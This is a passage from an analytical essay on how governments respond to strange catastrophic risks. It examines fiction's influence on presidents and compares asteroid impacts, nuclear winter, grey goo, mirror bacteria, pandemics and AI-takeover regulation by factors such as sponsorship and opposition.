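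Several organisations repeat the story without providing independent evidence. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* takes it from Kaplan's book, and the Modern War Institute at West Point summarises a talk he gave. Kaplan himself writes that films rarely influence policy. He also mentions that Vessey had grown used to such questions from Reagan, so Reagan presumably asked others that didn't change policy.

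After seeing *WarGames*, Reagan asked about computer break-ins, which experts could check. He did not ask whether a teenager could start a nuclear war, the least likely part of the film.

### Clinton and *The Cobra Event*

Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event*, published in November 1997, is about a deranged scientist who infects New Yorkers with a virus engineered partly from smallpox and partly from an insect virus. Bill Clinton read it soon afterwards. *Terrorists and biological weapons* (Wright, 2006) gives the most detailed account of what happened next, based on documents, memoirs and interviews with nine people involved in the policy.

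Clinton wrote in his autobiography that he heard about the novel that December from Craig Venter, a genome scientist and entrepreneur. Clinton had asked Venter whether terrorists could combine smallpox with another deadly virus. Venter said it was possible and told him to read Preston's book. If Clinton remembered this correctly, he was worried about a virus like the one in the novel before he read it.

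Clinton then asked senior officials what they thought of the book, and one at the Pentagon called its plot "theoretically plausible". On 10 April 1998 he put the same question to seven outside experts in front of his cabinet, and they told him the danger was real. The experts later proposed spending almost $2 billion over five years. In June, Clinton asked Congress to add about $300 million to the next year's budget for defence against biological and chemical terrorism.

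The terrorism scholar Martha Crenshaw, quoted by Time, wrote that Clinton held the April meeting "as a result of having read" *The Cobra Event*. Clinton gave a longer list of reasons in *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad* (1999), published in the Public Papers of the Presidents. He began with real attacks, including the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center and the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, and the size of the old Soviet weapons programmes. He mentioned the novel only after these, and said its sources had seemed credible to him. He also said that novelists who imagine the future are sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

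In October 1997, the month before the novel came out, a Pentagon advisory panel recommended an extra $1 billion for chemical and biological defence, and Congress was already paying for emergency response teams. Steven Simon, who worked on counter-terrorism at the White House, thought Clinton had made up his mind before the April meeting. Most of the new money would probably have come anyway, though the novel may have brought the meeting forward and made Clinton keener on the spending.

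People who wanted the government to do more also helped shape the novel. Richard Danzig, a member of the administration who had been warning about biological terrorism, introduced Preston to people in government and suggested changes to the book. Frank Young, who had run the health department's emergency preparedness office, advised Preston. Clinton's question was sensible, but Young and Venter, who already shared his fear, then helped choose the seven experts who would answer it and sat among them.

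MIT Technology Review asked C. J. Peters, a leading expert on dangerous viruses at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), about the virus in the novel. "No way in hell it would work," he said. The magazine's article, *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998), criticized the government for preparing for an imaginary disease while tuberculosis and malaria each killed roughly three million people a year.

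Some officials among Wright's sources thought the focus on biological weapons drew attention away from more likely attacks. Congress's auditors reported in 1997 that terrorists preferred bombs, which were easier to make and more predictable. Paul Pillar, then deputy head of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, recalled that emergency exercises were "always a chemical or biological exercise". In August 1998, al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in Africa, killing 224 people.

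But the threat of biological attack was real, and letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001. Much of the money Clinton requested would also have been useful against less exotic diseases than Preston's. Wright lists $51 million for a stockpile of antibiotics and other drugs, $43 million for the CDC to detect outbreaks and communicate better, and $10 million for research that included gene sequencing. The novel seems to have distorted officials' exercises and discussions more than their spending.

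### *Deep Impact*, *Armageddon* and Spaceguard

Chapman wrote in October 1998 that the summer's two asteroid films were "beginning to force more serious consideration" of impacts. He had testified at the House hearing on 21 May, so he was well placed to notice. But he didn't name any official whom the films had persuaded, and the order of events leaves little government action that the films could explain. Before either film opened, NASA already had its goal of finding the large asteroids, and the false alarm over 1997 XF11 had come in March. *Deep Impact* opened only two weeks before the hearing, and *Armageddon* opened after it, in July.

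The chairman, Dana Rohrabacher, opened the hearing by praising George Brown for his years of pressing the government to catalogue asteroids, according to *Asteroids* (1998), a NASA memo. Not all witnesses played up the drama, and Chapman (1998), in *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids*, told members that people could "still sleep well at night". The subcommittee asked for an action plan for the search and received one on 9 June. Brown had wanted such a plan for years, so the hearing would probably have gone much the same way without a film in the cinemas.

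Politicians found the films useful for making a point, but public excitement about them evidently didn't lead to a bigger budget. SpaceNews reported that at a later hearing, Representative Anthony Weiner said that if the country could put $100 million into "a summer flick", it could afford to protect people from real asteroids. Edward Weiler, NASA's head of space science, still thought it premature to plan a complete search for smaller asteroids. AFP's *NASA pressed to avert catastrophic Deep Impact* (2007) reported that the films had seized the public imagination but that NASA was still declining to spend more on the search.

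The asteroid search took its name from a novel, but it would probably have existed without fiction. In Arthur C. Clarke's 1973 novel *Rendezvous with Rama*, governments set up Project Spaceguard to watch for asteroids after one causes a catastrophe. Morrison's committee borrowed the name in 1992, with Clarke's encouragement, but by then Congress had already ordered the study. Chapman suggests that novels and films of the 1970s might have helped to interest scientists in the hazard around 1980, then adds "or perhaps not". The choice of name shows that scientists writing an official report were willing to remind people of science fiction, even when newspapers were making fun of the subject. NASA went on using the name for decades, so it probably did little harm.

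### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, linked Biden's concern about AI to a film. The two men had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David one weekend. Its villain is a rogue AI called "the Entity", which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned, "he saw plenty more to worry about" (Boak and O'Brien, 2023, *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly*). Reed was speaking to reporters as the White House prepared to announce the AI order, when the story was good publicity.

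Biden would almost certainly have issued the order without the film. He had been concerned about AI for some time, and in June 2023, a month before the film opened, he met civil society groups in San Francisco about it. His cabinet and his science advisers each discussed it at two meetings, and the order built on voluntary safety commitments that AI companies had already made.

Real AI products seem to have influenced the order's contents more clearly. Reed said that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had learned that software could imitate a person's voice from three seconds of recording. According to Boak and O'Brien, Biden made labelling AI-generated material a priority because of the possibility of fake images and sounds. The order also mentioned models that evade human control, which is closer to the film's plot, but prominent AI researchers had been warning about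 that all year.

### Why people reach for *The Terminator*

People often bring up *The Terminator* when they discuss AI, sometimes to mock those who worry about it. The political scientist Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, thinks this is because history has almost no examples of new technology threatening to end the world, while fiction has many. He also cites research suggesting that people don't process fiction and non-fiction in fundamentally different ways. Experts use fictional comparisons too. Ian Hogarth, who co-writes an annual report on AI, referred to *Jurassic Park* in a newspaper essay about the dangers of AI. Drezner is surprised only that people don't make such comparisons more often.

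This argument reverses Wiener's explanation of neglect, because a film can supply something like the missing memory of a catastrophe. That would help explain why the heavy science fiction viewers in Young and Carpenter's experiment opposed autonomous weapons more than other people did. It would also explain how a film could prompt a president to ask a question that a written briefing hadn't prompted.

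People remember a film's details along with its warning, and the details can mislead them. The robots in *The Terminator* have bodies and guns, unlike the software that Amodei warned about. Someone who pictures those robots can see none around and conclude that there is nothing to worry about. A film can also suggest the wrong remedy, as Mellor argues about asteroid stories that need a hero with a weapon.

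### Science fiction and the Air Force in space

When the United States began planning for military action in space, officials had no past wars there to learn from. Slaughter (2024), an Air Force officer, argues in *The Wrath of Khong* that popular science fiction took the place of history between 1947 and 1967. *The Wrath of Khong* examines three ideas that were common in the stories of the time: that space is a frontier, that weapons there could bring nuclear apocalypse, and that human crews must be at the centre of space travel.

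To judge how officials used these ideas, Slaughter borrowed a framework from Yuen Foong Khong, a political scientist who had studied how American leaders used historical comparisons during the Vietnam War. Khong identified six things that a comparison can do for a policymaker.

| Task | Did science fiction help? |
| --- | --- |
| Define the situation | Yes, for all three ideas |
| Assess what is at stake | Only vaguely, by linking policies to broad fears such as communism |
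| Suggest what to do | Yes, for all three |
| Predict whether a policy will succeed | No |
| Judge whether a policy is morally right | Yes, for all three |
| Warn of the dangers of other options | Yes for nuclear apocalypse and human crews, no for the frontier |

Fiction helped partly by providing a shared vocabulary. The word "spaceship" comes from an 1894 novel and "blast off" from a 1937 story. But an official who wanted to know whether a policy would work could learn little from a novel, because its author decides how it ends. A past war at least had a real outcome, though Khong found that leaders often chose misleading historical comparisons.

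The belief in human crews may have been expensive. Stories tended to offer a choice between astronauts and machines that thought for themselves and might take over. According to Slaughter, officials rarely considered controlling spacecraft from the ground, although scientists recommended it. The Air Force designed an orbital glider called Dyna-Soar for reconnaissance and bombing, but carrying a crew left much less room for equipment. The Air Force requested $58 million for the glider in 1961 and $106 million the next year, but never flew it in space.

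Slaughter shows that the programmes resembled the stories, which is weaker evidence than an official saying that a story influenced a decision. Pilots ran the Air Force and would have wanted to fly in space whatever they had read. The Soviet Union was also ahead in human spaceflight, which gave American presidents a reason to want astronauts. Slaughter acknowledges both pressures and says it is hard to separate the influence of fiction from Cold War fears. The government eventually cancelled the Air Force's planned space station in June 1969 because of its cost, and the service concentrated on satellites operated from the ground.

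## Comparing the cases, including risks that faded

Governments have spent money or made rules on asteroid impacts, recombinant DNA, gain-of-function research, solar geoengineering and AI takeover. All five are famous partly because governments acted, so studying them alone could make strangeness look like less of an obstacle to government action than it is.

Nuclear winter and self-replicating nanomachines are useful additions because both became well known without prompting much government action. Scientists first gave a detailed warning about mirror bacteria in December 2024, so that case is still unfolding. Pandemic preparedness before 2020 can serve as a control, since governments neglected pandemics even though they were deadly and familiar.

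### Nuclear winter

In October 1983, five scientists, including Carl Sagan, told a conference in Washington that smoke and dust from a nuclear war could cool the world by 15°C or more. They drew on the Alvarez team's explanation of how the dinosaurs died and on Paul Crutzen's work on smoke from burning forests and industry. In 1984, Sagan debated Edward Teller on the subject before Congress, and the National Academy of Sciences published a study. Nuclear winter reached step 2 of the uptake scale in about a year.

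Nuclear winter theory got no further. The Reagan administration was building up its nuclear arsenal, and the theory implied that using those weapons could starve countries that had taken no part in the war. Schoch-Spana and colleagues interviewed seven people involved in the debate. One said the Defense Nuclear Agency withdrew a research grant because the work "supported nuclear winter theory". Another recalled that a NASA administrator phoned him the night before a 1982 conference and forbade him to present his findings. According to the strangeness argument, scientists will fear for their careers. These scientists did, but mainly because officials disliked the theory's policy implications. Officials would have had less reason to suppress the theory if they had merely thought it silly.

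The science was also open to criticism. Sagan's group had used an extreme scenario, a war of 5,000 megatons, and in 1986 two other scientists argued that the result would be more like a "nuclear autumn". Interest faded after the Cold War. A 2024 report from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory argues that American security planners are neglecting the risk, according to defensehub's summary, *Reevaluating the Unthinkable*.

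Congress authorised a new study in 2021, according to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025). The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's warheads, paid for it. The National Academies published the study as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which found major uncertainties at every stage of the calculation and recommended systematic comparisons of the models. Nuclear winter is still at step 2 more than forty years after the first warning.

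### Grey goo

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the American engineer K. Eric Drexler described molecule-sized machines that could build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If each machine took 1,000 seconds to copy itself and never ran short of materials or energy, one machine would become 68 billion in ten hours, after 36 doublings. Drexler worried that such machines might escape and turn the living world into more of themselves, a danger known as grey goo.

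Officials paid little attention until about 2000, when governments began spending heavily on nanotechnology, which in practice meant new materials and very small particles. That year Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, repeated the warning in *Wired* magazine. Researchers who wanted the new money had good reason to dissociate themselves from the warning. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued that Drexler's machines could not work, and in 2003 he told Drexler in print that Drexler and those around him "have scared our children".

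An American nanotechnology law of December 2003 ordered a study that would consider self-replicating machines. The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to look at nanotechnology as a whole. Their 2004 report found no evidence that anyone could build self-replicating machines and advised regulators to concentrate on whether tiny particles harmed people's health. By then Drexler himself had co-written a paper arguing that manufacturers would not need machines that could replicate in the wild, and that a runaway accident was therefore unlikely.

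Grey goo therefore stopped at step 2. Ridicule may have played a part, but officials also asked experts about the risk and got a reasonable answer. If the danger was never real, governments did no harm by not acting on it.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things exist in only one of two mirror-image forms, which are like left and right gloves. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would consist entirely of the opposite forms. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (December 2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned that such bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants and spread out of control. The 38 authors included some who had hoped to create mirror bacteria, and the group wrote that most of its members "were initially skeptical" of the danger. They recommended that governments forbid research aimed at making mirror organisms and that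 funders refuse to pay for it. Under their proposal, useful work on individual mirror molecules could continue.

Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that a group writing in *Science* raised this worry in 1992. Yet in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a team that wanted to build mirror cells. That year Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, also began paying Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study biosecurity problems, including the risk from mirror cells. Ornes, in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, traces the interest to a suggestion from someone in Open Philanthropy's biosecurity group.

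Officials responded quickly to the 2024 warning. In January 2025 the Congressional Research Service (2025) published a briefing for Congress, and experts met for a roundtable that the UK government's *Mirror life* summarises. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) called catastrophic harm plausible but said the technology was probably at least a decade away. In July 2026 the U.S. Government banned federal funding for creating mirror organisms, in a footnote to its policy on gain-of-function research. Eleven days after the policy's date, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had "not yet articulated policy responses", although the paper was probably finished before the policy came out.

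Some scientists doubt the danger. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist, said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would compete badly with ordinary ones, and he was unconvinced by such an early alarm. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe told Ireland that many people she consults also think it is "too early" to act. The Obama White House gave the same reason for not acting on the risk of AI takeover in 2016.

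### Pandemics before 2020

A campaigner on bioterrorism told Schoch-Spana and colleagues that he found it hard to get appointments with senior congressional staff before the attacks of September 2001, but that members of Congress started contacting him on 12 September. The anthrax letters followed within weeks. Congress passed the Project BioShield Act in 2004, to speed up work on drugs and vaccines against biological threats, and the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act in 2006.

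The United States shows that a government can reach step 5, the highest step, on a risk and still neglect it. By 2019 the country had had a preparedness programme for more than a decade. Yet outbreaks had exposed weaknesses in its defences both before the 2006 law (SARS from 2002) and after it (a flu pandemic in 2009 and Ebola in West Africa in 2014). One interviewee recalled Richard Burr, then chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, saying that only about five members of Congress truly understood biological threats.

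Even COVID-19 did not end the neglect of biological threats. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) urged President Trump in September to restore the White House's biodefence capacity.

### Nine risks side by side

In the table, strangeness means how bizarre a risk seemed when people first raised it with officials or the press. Cost means what the government would have had to give up to take the first step beyond a study. A sponsor has to be someone inside government who stayed interested. A rule that binds only people who take federal money counts as a full step 4, which is generous. The pandemic row stops at the end of 2019.

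| Risk | Strangeness at first | Sponsor | Focusing event | Cost of first step | Organised opposition | Highest step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asteroid impacts | High: columnists mocked Quayle | Representative George Brown | Comet in 1994, false alarm in 1998, Chelyabinsk in 2013 | Low: a few million dollars a year | Weak: astronomers wanting the same money | 5: search programme since 1998 |
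| Recombinant DNA | Medium: new organisms, but known safety methods | NIH | None: no known accident | Low: conditions on grants | Weak at first | 5: guidelines in force since 1976 |
| Gain-of-function research | Low: laboratory accidents had happened before | White House science office | Bird flu studies in 2011, accidents in 2014, COVID-19 | Low: conditions on grants | Strong: many virologists | 4: funding rules, often replaced |
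| Solar geoengineering | High: dimming the Sun | State legislators for bans, ARIA for research | None: only a hurricane rumour | Low: a ban is nearly free | Weak against bans, strong against research | 4 for bans, 3 for research |
| AI takeover | High: laughter at a White House briefing | Biden White House, European Commission | None before the first rules | Low: companies report their own tests | Strong: many AI companies | 4: laws in the EU and California |
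| Nuclear winter | Medium: vast scale, but a familiar cause | None that lasted | None: no nuclear war | High: rethinking the arsenal | Strong: the Reagan administration | 2: studies in 1984 and 2025 |
| Grey goo | High: machines that consume all life | None that lasted | None: no such machines | Low: banning what nobody could build | Strong: leading nanotechnology researchers | 2: studies ordered in 2003 |
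| Mirror bacteria | High: even the authors were sceptical | White House science office | None: no such organisms | Low: refusing grants | Weak: a few sceptics | 4: ban on federal funding |
| Pandemics to 2019 | Low: influenza killed millions in 1918 | Congress, health department | Anthrax letters in 2001, several outbreaks | High: hundreds of millions of dollars | Weak: critics of biodefence spending | 5: programme under a 2006 law |

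### Strange risks that advanced

Asteroid impacts and nuclear winter are the most revealing pair to compare. The theories share some physics, since both predict that material in the air will block sunlight and ruin harvests. Both reached policymakers in Washington in the same decade, and Sagan and Teller argued about both. Newspapers ridiculed the asteroid threat, whereas nuclear winter got a National Academy study within about a year. Yet the government eventually did more about asteroids, which suggests that ridicule was not the main obstacle. A telescope search threatened only some astronomers' budgets, but taking nuclear winter seriously meant questioning the central weapon of American defence.

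Grey goo and mirror bacteria are about equally strange. Both are artificial, copy themselves, could overwhelm living things and do not yet exist. Banning either would also have had almost no downside. Yet the warning about mirror bacteria produced a funding ban in 19 months, while the warning about grey goo led only to official studies. One reason is that 38 specialists signed the warning about mirror bacteria, some of them giving up their own ambition to make one, while a Nobel laureate publicly contradicted Drexler. Another is that a mirror bacterium should work much as an ordinary one does, but chemists disputed whether Drexler's machines could work at all.

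The timing was also lucky. The White House was already rewriting its rules on dangerous biology because of COVID-19, so officials could address mirror bacteria by adding a footnote. In 2004, officials had no comparable rule to which they could add nanomachines.

A defender of the strangeness argument can fairly reply that the low standing of the people who warn and the implausibility of the mechanism are both part of what makes a risk strange. On that view, mirror bacteria were less strange than grey goo from the day the article appeared in *Science*, even though they sound just as much like a film. Cara (2026) opens *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* by comparing them to the mirror universe of science fiction, and then takes the scientists' worry seriously. The comparison between these two risks is therefore mainly evidence against the idea that resemblance to fiction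 keeps governments from taking up a risk.

### Familiar risks that stalled

Gain-of-function research was a more familiar danger than recombinant DNA had been, and by 2011 officials had decades of experience with laboratory safety. They regulated both by attaching conditions to federal grants, which cost little. But the recombinant DNA guidelines have lasted fifty years, while the government has repeatedly replaced its gain-of-function rules. Virologists' resistance and the blame placed on the research for COVID-19 explain this difference better than strangeness does.

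Pandemics reached step 5, but mostly after a strange event rather than a familiar one. Influenza had killed people every winter without producing anything like the laws of 2004 and 2006. Congress acted only after someone mailed anthrax powder in envelopes, a method of attack most people had never thought about. Before that, Defense Secretary William Cohen had held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television to show how small an amount of anthrax would endanger a city, which a campaigner later called "transformative". The stranger threat of a biological attack seems to have attracted money that also helped with natural pandemics, as we would expect if dread drives demand for protection.

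Nuclear war is also a familiar danger. Some people who worked on nuclear winter thought audiences had already heard so much about blast and radiation that they could not take in another horror. Familiarity with nuclear war may have made nuclear winter easier to ignore.

### Events with and without a proposal

NASA had no up-to-date asteroid plan to adopt when the comet came in 1994, but plans existed by the time of the false alarm in 1998.

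The anthrax letters resembled the false alarm in this respect. D. A. Henderson, who had led the campaign to eradicate smallpox, founded a biodefence centre at Johns Hopkins in 1998. Its members wrote recommendations and ran an exercise called Dark Winter, in which senior officials responded to an imaginary smallpox attack. Congress could draw on several years of this work after the letters arrived, but it did not pass the first of the two laws until 2004.

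Recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria both led to rules without a disaster. In each case, scientists proposed that funders attach a condition to money they already controlled. So a focusing event isn't necessary when a proposal requires little new spending. A proposal isn't sufficient by itself, however. Public health experts had plenty of plans after SARS and Ebola, but those plans needed large budgets every year, including years without outbreaks.

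In 1994, there was no plan that NASA was willing to carry out with the money it had. This is a narrower and fairer claim than "no proposal was ready", which is easy to say in hindsight. The Spaceguard report of 1992 was a proposal, with a price and a number of telescopes, and if the effort had succeeded in 1994, someone explaining why would have pointed to the report.

### Which factor fits best

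We can compare the five factors by counting across the 36 possible pairs of the nine risks. For each factor, we leave out pairs in which both risks score the same or have reached the same step, then check which risk in each remaining pair went further. Pandemics were less strange than grey goo and went further, so that pair supports the strangeness argument. Nuclear winter was less strange than AI takeover but did not get as far, so that pair contradicts it. For solar geoengineering, the count uses the bans.

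| Supposed advantage | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seeming less strange | 11 | 6 |
| Having a sponsor | 14 | 0 |
| A focusing event | 12 | 1 |
| A cheap first step | 6 | 5 |
| Weak opposition | 16 | 0 |

Sponsorship and weak opposition fit the cases best, and strangeness fits noticeably worse. Each risk appears in eight pairs, so one odd case can change the results of many pairs, and these counts are therefore not statistics in the usual sense.

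The result for sponsors is partly circular. A government can't adopt a rule unless someone in office wants it, so any risk that reached step 4 was bound to have a sponsor. The claim is useful only if we can identify sponsors before the government acts. George Brown could have been identified early, since he pushed for asteroid studies years before NASA had a programme. But nothing before July 2026 suggested that the White House science office would be the sponsor for mirror bacteria.

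The result for weak opposition is more informative. No risk with strong opposition got past step 4, and every risk with weak opposition reached at least that step. People usually organise against a rule only once it looks likely, so strong opposition should be more common among risks that have gone far. The table shows the opposite. But opposition isn't decisive, since governments adopted binding rules on both AI takeover and gain-of-function research despite determined resistance.

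Time probably explains part of the success of focusing events. Asteroids and pandemics are natural hazards that produce another scare every few years, and step 5 takes years to reach. An older risk therefore tends to have both more events and a higher score, even if the events did little to raise that score.

### Scores a critic could reverse

The result for strangeness is fragile because several of the scores are debatable. Someone who believes in the giggle factor could say that asteroids were never very strange, because the Oregon students did not dismiss them. They could also lower mirror bacteria to step 2, arguing that a footnote with no working guidance to support it is hardly a rule. With those two changes, 16 pairs would support the strangeness argument and 4 would count against it.

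A critic of the strangeness explanation could count pandemic preparedness as step 3 because the programme was plainly inadequate. That one change would make the strangeness tally 8 pairs for and 11 against. It would also make a cheap first step look like an excellent predictor, with 12 pairs for and 1 against. Weak opposition would still have 14 pairs for and 2 against under either critic's changes.

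Other scores could change too. Nuclear winter might deserve step 3, because federal agencies funded some research on it in the 1980s, although that funding later ran out. ChatGPT's release in 2022 could count as the focusing event for AI takeover, although it harmed nobody. The bans on solar geoengineering are the hardest to score. Legislators passed them largely because of fears about chemtrails, so a critic could say that the bans address a different, imaginary risk and that the real technology has reached only step 3, through British research funding.

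### What nine cases can't settle

Even with only two possible values each, five factors would give 32 combinations, and nine risks can cover at most nine of them. Only two pairs of risks in the table differ in strangeness alone. Recombinant DNA seemed less strange than mirror bacteria or solar geoengineering, matched both on the other four factors (counting the geoengineering bans), and went one step further. But a rule has to last for years to reach step 5, and the first rules on mirror bacteria and solar geoengineering date only from 2026 and 2024, so their newness could explain the difference as well as strangeness could. The factors can also affect one another. A risk may fail to find a sponsor because it sounds absurd, and the table would then make the harm done by ridicule look like the result of lacking a sponsor.

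Hindsight affects the scoring too. After years of hearings and laws about AI takeover, it is hard to judge how strange the idea seemed in 2014. Grey goo is easy to call far-fetched now that fear of it has faded. A better method would be to give independent raters only newspapers and official papers from the time, with the names and later history removed. Nobody appears to have done this.

Most of the evidence is American, and other countries sometimes responded very differently to the same risk. Britain and Australia did little about asteroids, while the EU has gone further than the United States on AI. If the table had a separate score for each country, national institutions might explain more of the differences than any feature of the risks.

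The most serious problem is the missing cases. Nuclear winter and grey goo are failures that everyone in the field has heard of, but a warning that was dropped after a seminar leaves no report to find. Mirror bacteria came close to being such a case. After the 1992 warning in *Science*, nobody assessed the subject thoroughly for 32 years, and funders on three continents supported work that might have led to the organisms. If nobody at a private foundation had suggested another look, the danger would probably still be missing from lists of neglected risks.
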